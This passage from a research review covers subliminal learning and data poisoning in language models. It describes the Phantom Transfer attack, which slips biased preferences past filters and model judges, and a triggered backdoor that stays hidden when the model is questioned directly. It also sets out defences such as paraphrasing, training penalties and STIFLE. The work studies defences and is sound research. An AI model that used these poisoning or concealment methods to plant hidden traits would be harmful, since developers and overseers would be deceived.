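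In this experiment, the paraphrasing itself added the trait. Developers could run the same risk if they paraphrase training data with a copy of the model they are about to train and that copy has an unwanted trait. But the result isn't a backdoor, because the preference appears in answers to ordinary questions that contain no trigger.

Filtering can also add a trait through the choice of which samples to keep, even though it leaves those samples unchanged. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests a method that selects from ordinary preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked. Training on the selected pairs strengthened a chosen trait more than training on a random subset did. Unlike ordinary subliminal learning, this worked across different student models. The paper also presents SALVE, a method that can use the selected data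 to recover prompts describing the hidden trait.

### Limits of subliminal learning

Subliminal learning may depend heavily on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to a model and trains only those. As they added more weights, the effect grew and then shrank. It disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with methods like LoRA.

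This makes the effect less worrying for developers who train all the weights. The implications for the experiments on OpenAI's models, including the paraphrasing study, are less clear because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The effect also takes a lot of data. Demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), compared with 250 documents for the gibberish backdoor.

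### Phantom Transfer and data-level defences

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack that works even when the teacher and student are different models. The researchers prompted the teacher to love one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and had it write very short answers to everyday instructions. They removed answers that referred to the target, which left samples such as a three-word definition of an API. They then fine-tuned four student models and asked each 50 questions such as "Name your favorite country".

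This version of the attack has no trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of answers that name the target. Students trained on clean answers averaged 0.25%. The next table shows the results after each defence, averaged over four students and four targets, with Gemma-3 as the teacher.

| Defence | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of samples, as a control | 55.7% |
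| Word-frequency filter | 51.6% |
| Word-frequency filter with a clean version of the dataset for comparison | 52.8% |
| Language model as judge | 53.3% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing of every answer by another model | 35.9% |

None of the filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned samples in the Phantom Transfer datasets. The basic word-frequency filter and the basic judge did each catch every poisoned sample in a standard attack that uses a rare trigger word. Every answer in the Phantom Transfer datasets came from the biased teacher, so removing a few per cent of them had little effect.

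Paraphrasing cut the average success rate by over a third, though Draganov and colleagues call the reduction marginal. The rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of student and target. Each combination had only one training run per defence, but such a consistent fall suggests that paraphrasing removed part of the pattern.

They also tested five other filters with GPT-4.1 mini as the student. One was a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, an advantage no real defender would have. It reduced the Stalin attack's success rate to 0%, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. The classifier was best at recognising the pro-Stalin samples, which probably explains the difference.

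It is unclear what carries the trait. Draganov and colleagues suggest that most language models learn similar associations between certain wording and subjects such as Britain. A commenter on an earlier post, *subliminal learning across models*, prefers to call this "subtle generalization" and to reserve "subliminal learning" for effects that don't transfer between models. In a later post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, the researchers say they can't identify the poison in a dataset even when they know its target. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

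Unlike with the gibberish backdoor, success depended on the share of poisoned samples. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. A commenter on the later post plausibly suggests that clean text does little to weaken a backdoor that depends on a rare trigger phrase, because it almost never contains the phrase, while ordinary answers can counteract a general change in a model's preferences.

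A filter that caught 99% of the poison would therefore be much more useful against Phantom Transfer. It would reduce a half-poisoned dataset to about 1% poison, probably too little to have much effect. Such a filter would be hard to build, because even a judge told exactly how the attack worked caught less than 6% of the poison.

### A triggered behaviour after paraphrasing

Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, meant to make the model favour Catholicism only when a prompt mentions Reagan. One copy of Gemma-3, prompted to love Reagan, rewrote the instructions, and another, prompted to love Catholicism, answered them. They then filtered out references to Reagan and Catholicism and mixed the remaining samples with an equal number of clean ones.

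The students named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned jazz, robotics or nothing in particular. Mentioning the United States also had some effect, so the trigger wasn't very precise. The behaviour persisted after both filtering by the fully informed judge and paraphrasing, but the reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favourite, worked much worse.

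This is evidence that an original trigger can still work after cleaning. The filters had removed Reagan's name from the training data, so the students had seen only traces of the trigger. The name itself still activated the behaviour, much as the full-strength pattern did in the PureGen experiments.

But the paraphrasing experiment doesn't show whether traces of a trigger can survive paraphrasing. As the paper describes this defence, the paraphraser rewrites only the answers. The traces are in the instructions, so they would have stayed unchanged.

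The trigger also made the behaviour harder to find after training. The researchers asked each model directly about its loyalties and favourite things, and another model judged the answers. In the version without a trigger, the judge found something wrong in every evaluation of the poisoned models and in 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. In the version with a trigger, the rate was 20% or less for three of the four student models.

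### Defences that change the training

The most successful defences against subliminal learning change how the student trains, or edit its weights afterwards. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) add a penalty that keeps the student's predictions close to those of the original model. The penalty is strongest early in training and fades to zero.

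They tested it on five models with up to 8 billion parameters. With number lists, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by 3.0 percentage points, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it by 0.2 points. With worked mathematics problems, the increases were 3.3 points without the penalty and 0.85 points with it, while the average gain on a mathematics test was almost the same (23.0 and 22.2 points). Paraphrasing the prompts often failed to stop the trait, and freezing some of the model's layers only partly helped.

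Egan and colleagues try to find a trait without knowing what it is. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher, then compares the resulting changes in its weights. The trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the changes due to useful skills should vary from task to task. STIFLE estimates the trait's direction as

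u ∝ S⁻¹ · m

where m is the average weight change and S is a matrix that describes how the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the parts that vary most, so what remains should mainly be the trait. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, STIFLE recovered the teacher's favourite animals, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of task performance.

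Like ProtoPurify, STIFLE edits weights, but it doesn't need examples of backdoored models. It always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so a tester has to amplify it and see how the model's behaviour changes. If the trait has a trigger, this check might reveal nothing unless the tester's prompts include the trigger. Both studies tested only traits that appear without a trigger.

### Whether cleaning can create a new trigger

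The closest evidence for an accidental new trigger comes from Nief and colleagues. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. During fine-tuning, they kept the system prompt (a short introduction that tells the model what it is) the same. They then tested the model with different system prompts. The table shows how often its answers mentioned wolves. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 8.9%.

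| System prompt in fine-tuning | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 97.9% | 13.0% |

The system prompt worked much like a trigger, although nobody had chosen it as one. It accompanied every training example, and the model learned to show the trait mainly when the prompt was present.

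A paraphraser could accidentally add a similar cue, for instance by starting every rewritten answer with the same phrase. If the paraphraser also had an unwanted trait, the student might learn to show that trait after the phrase. Cleaning would then have created a new trigger, though not from traces of the attacker's trigger. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The triggered version of Phantom Transfer comes closer in one respect, because a rewriting model put the traces of the trigger into the instructions. But the researchers had prompted that model to do so, so it resembles a deliberately altered purifier more than an unaltered one that fails to remove a trigger.

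The two-model comparison for finding second backdoors in images would also work for text, but the tester would have to paraphrase the instructions as well as the answers, because the instructions contain the trigger.
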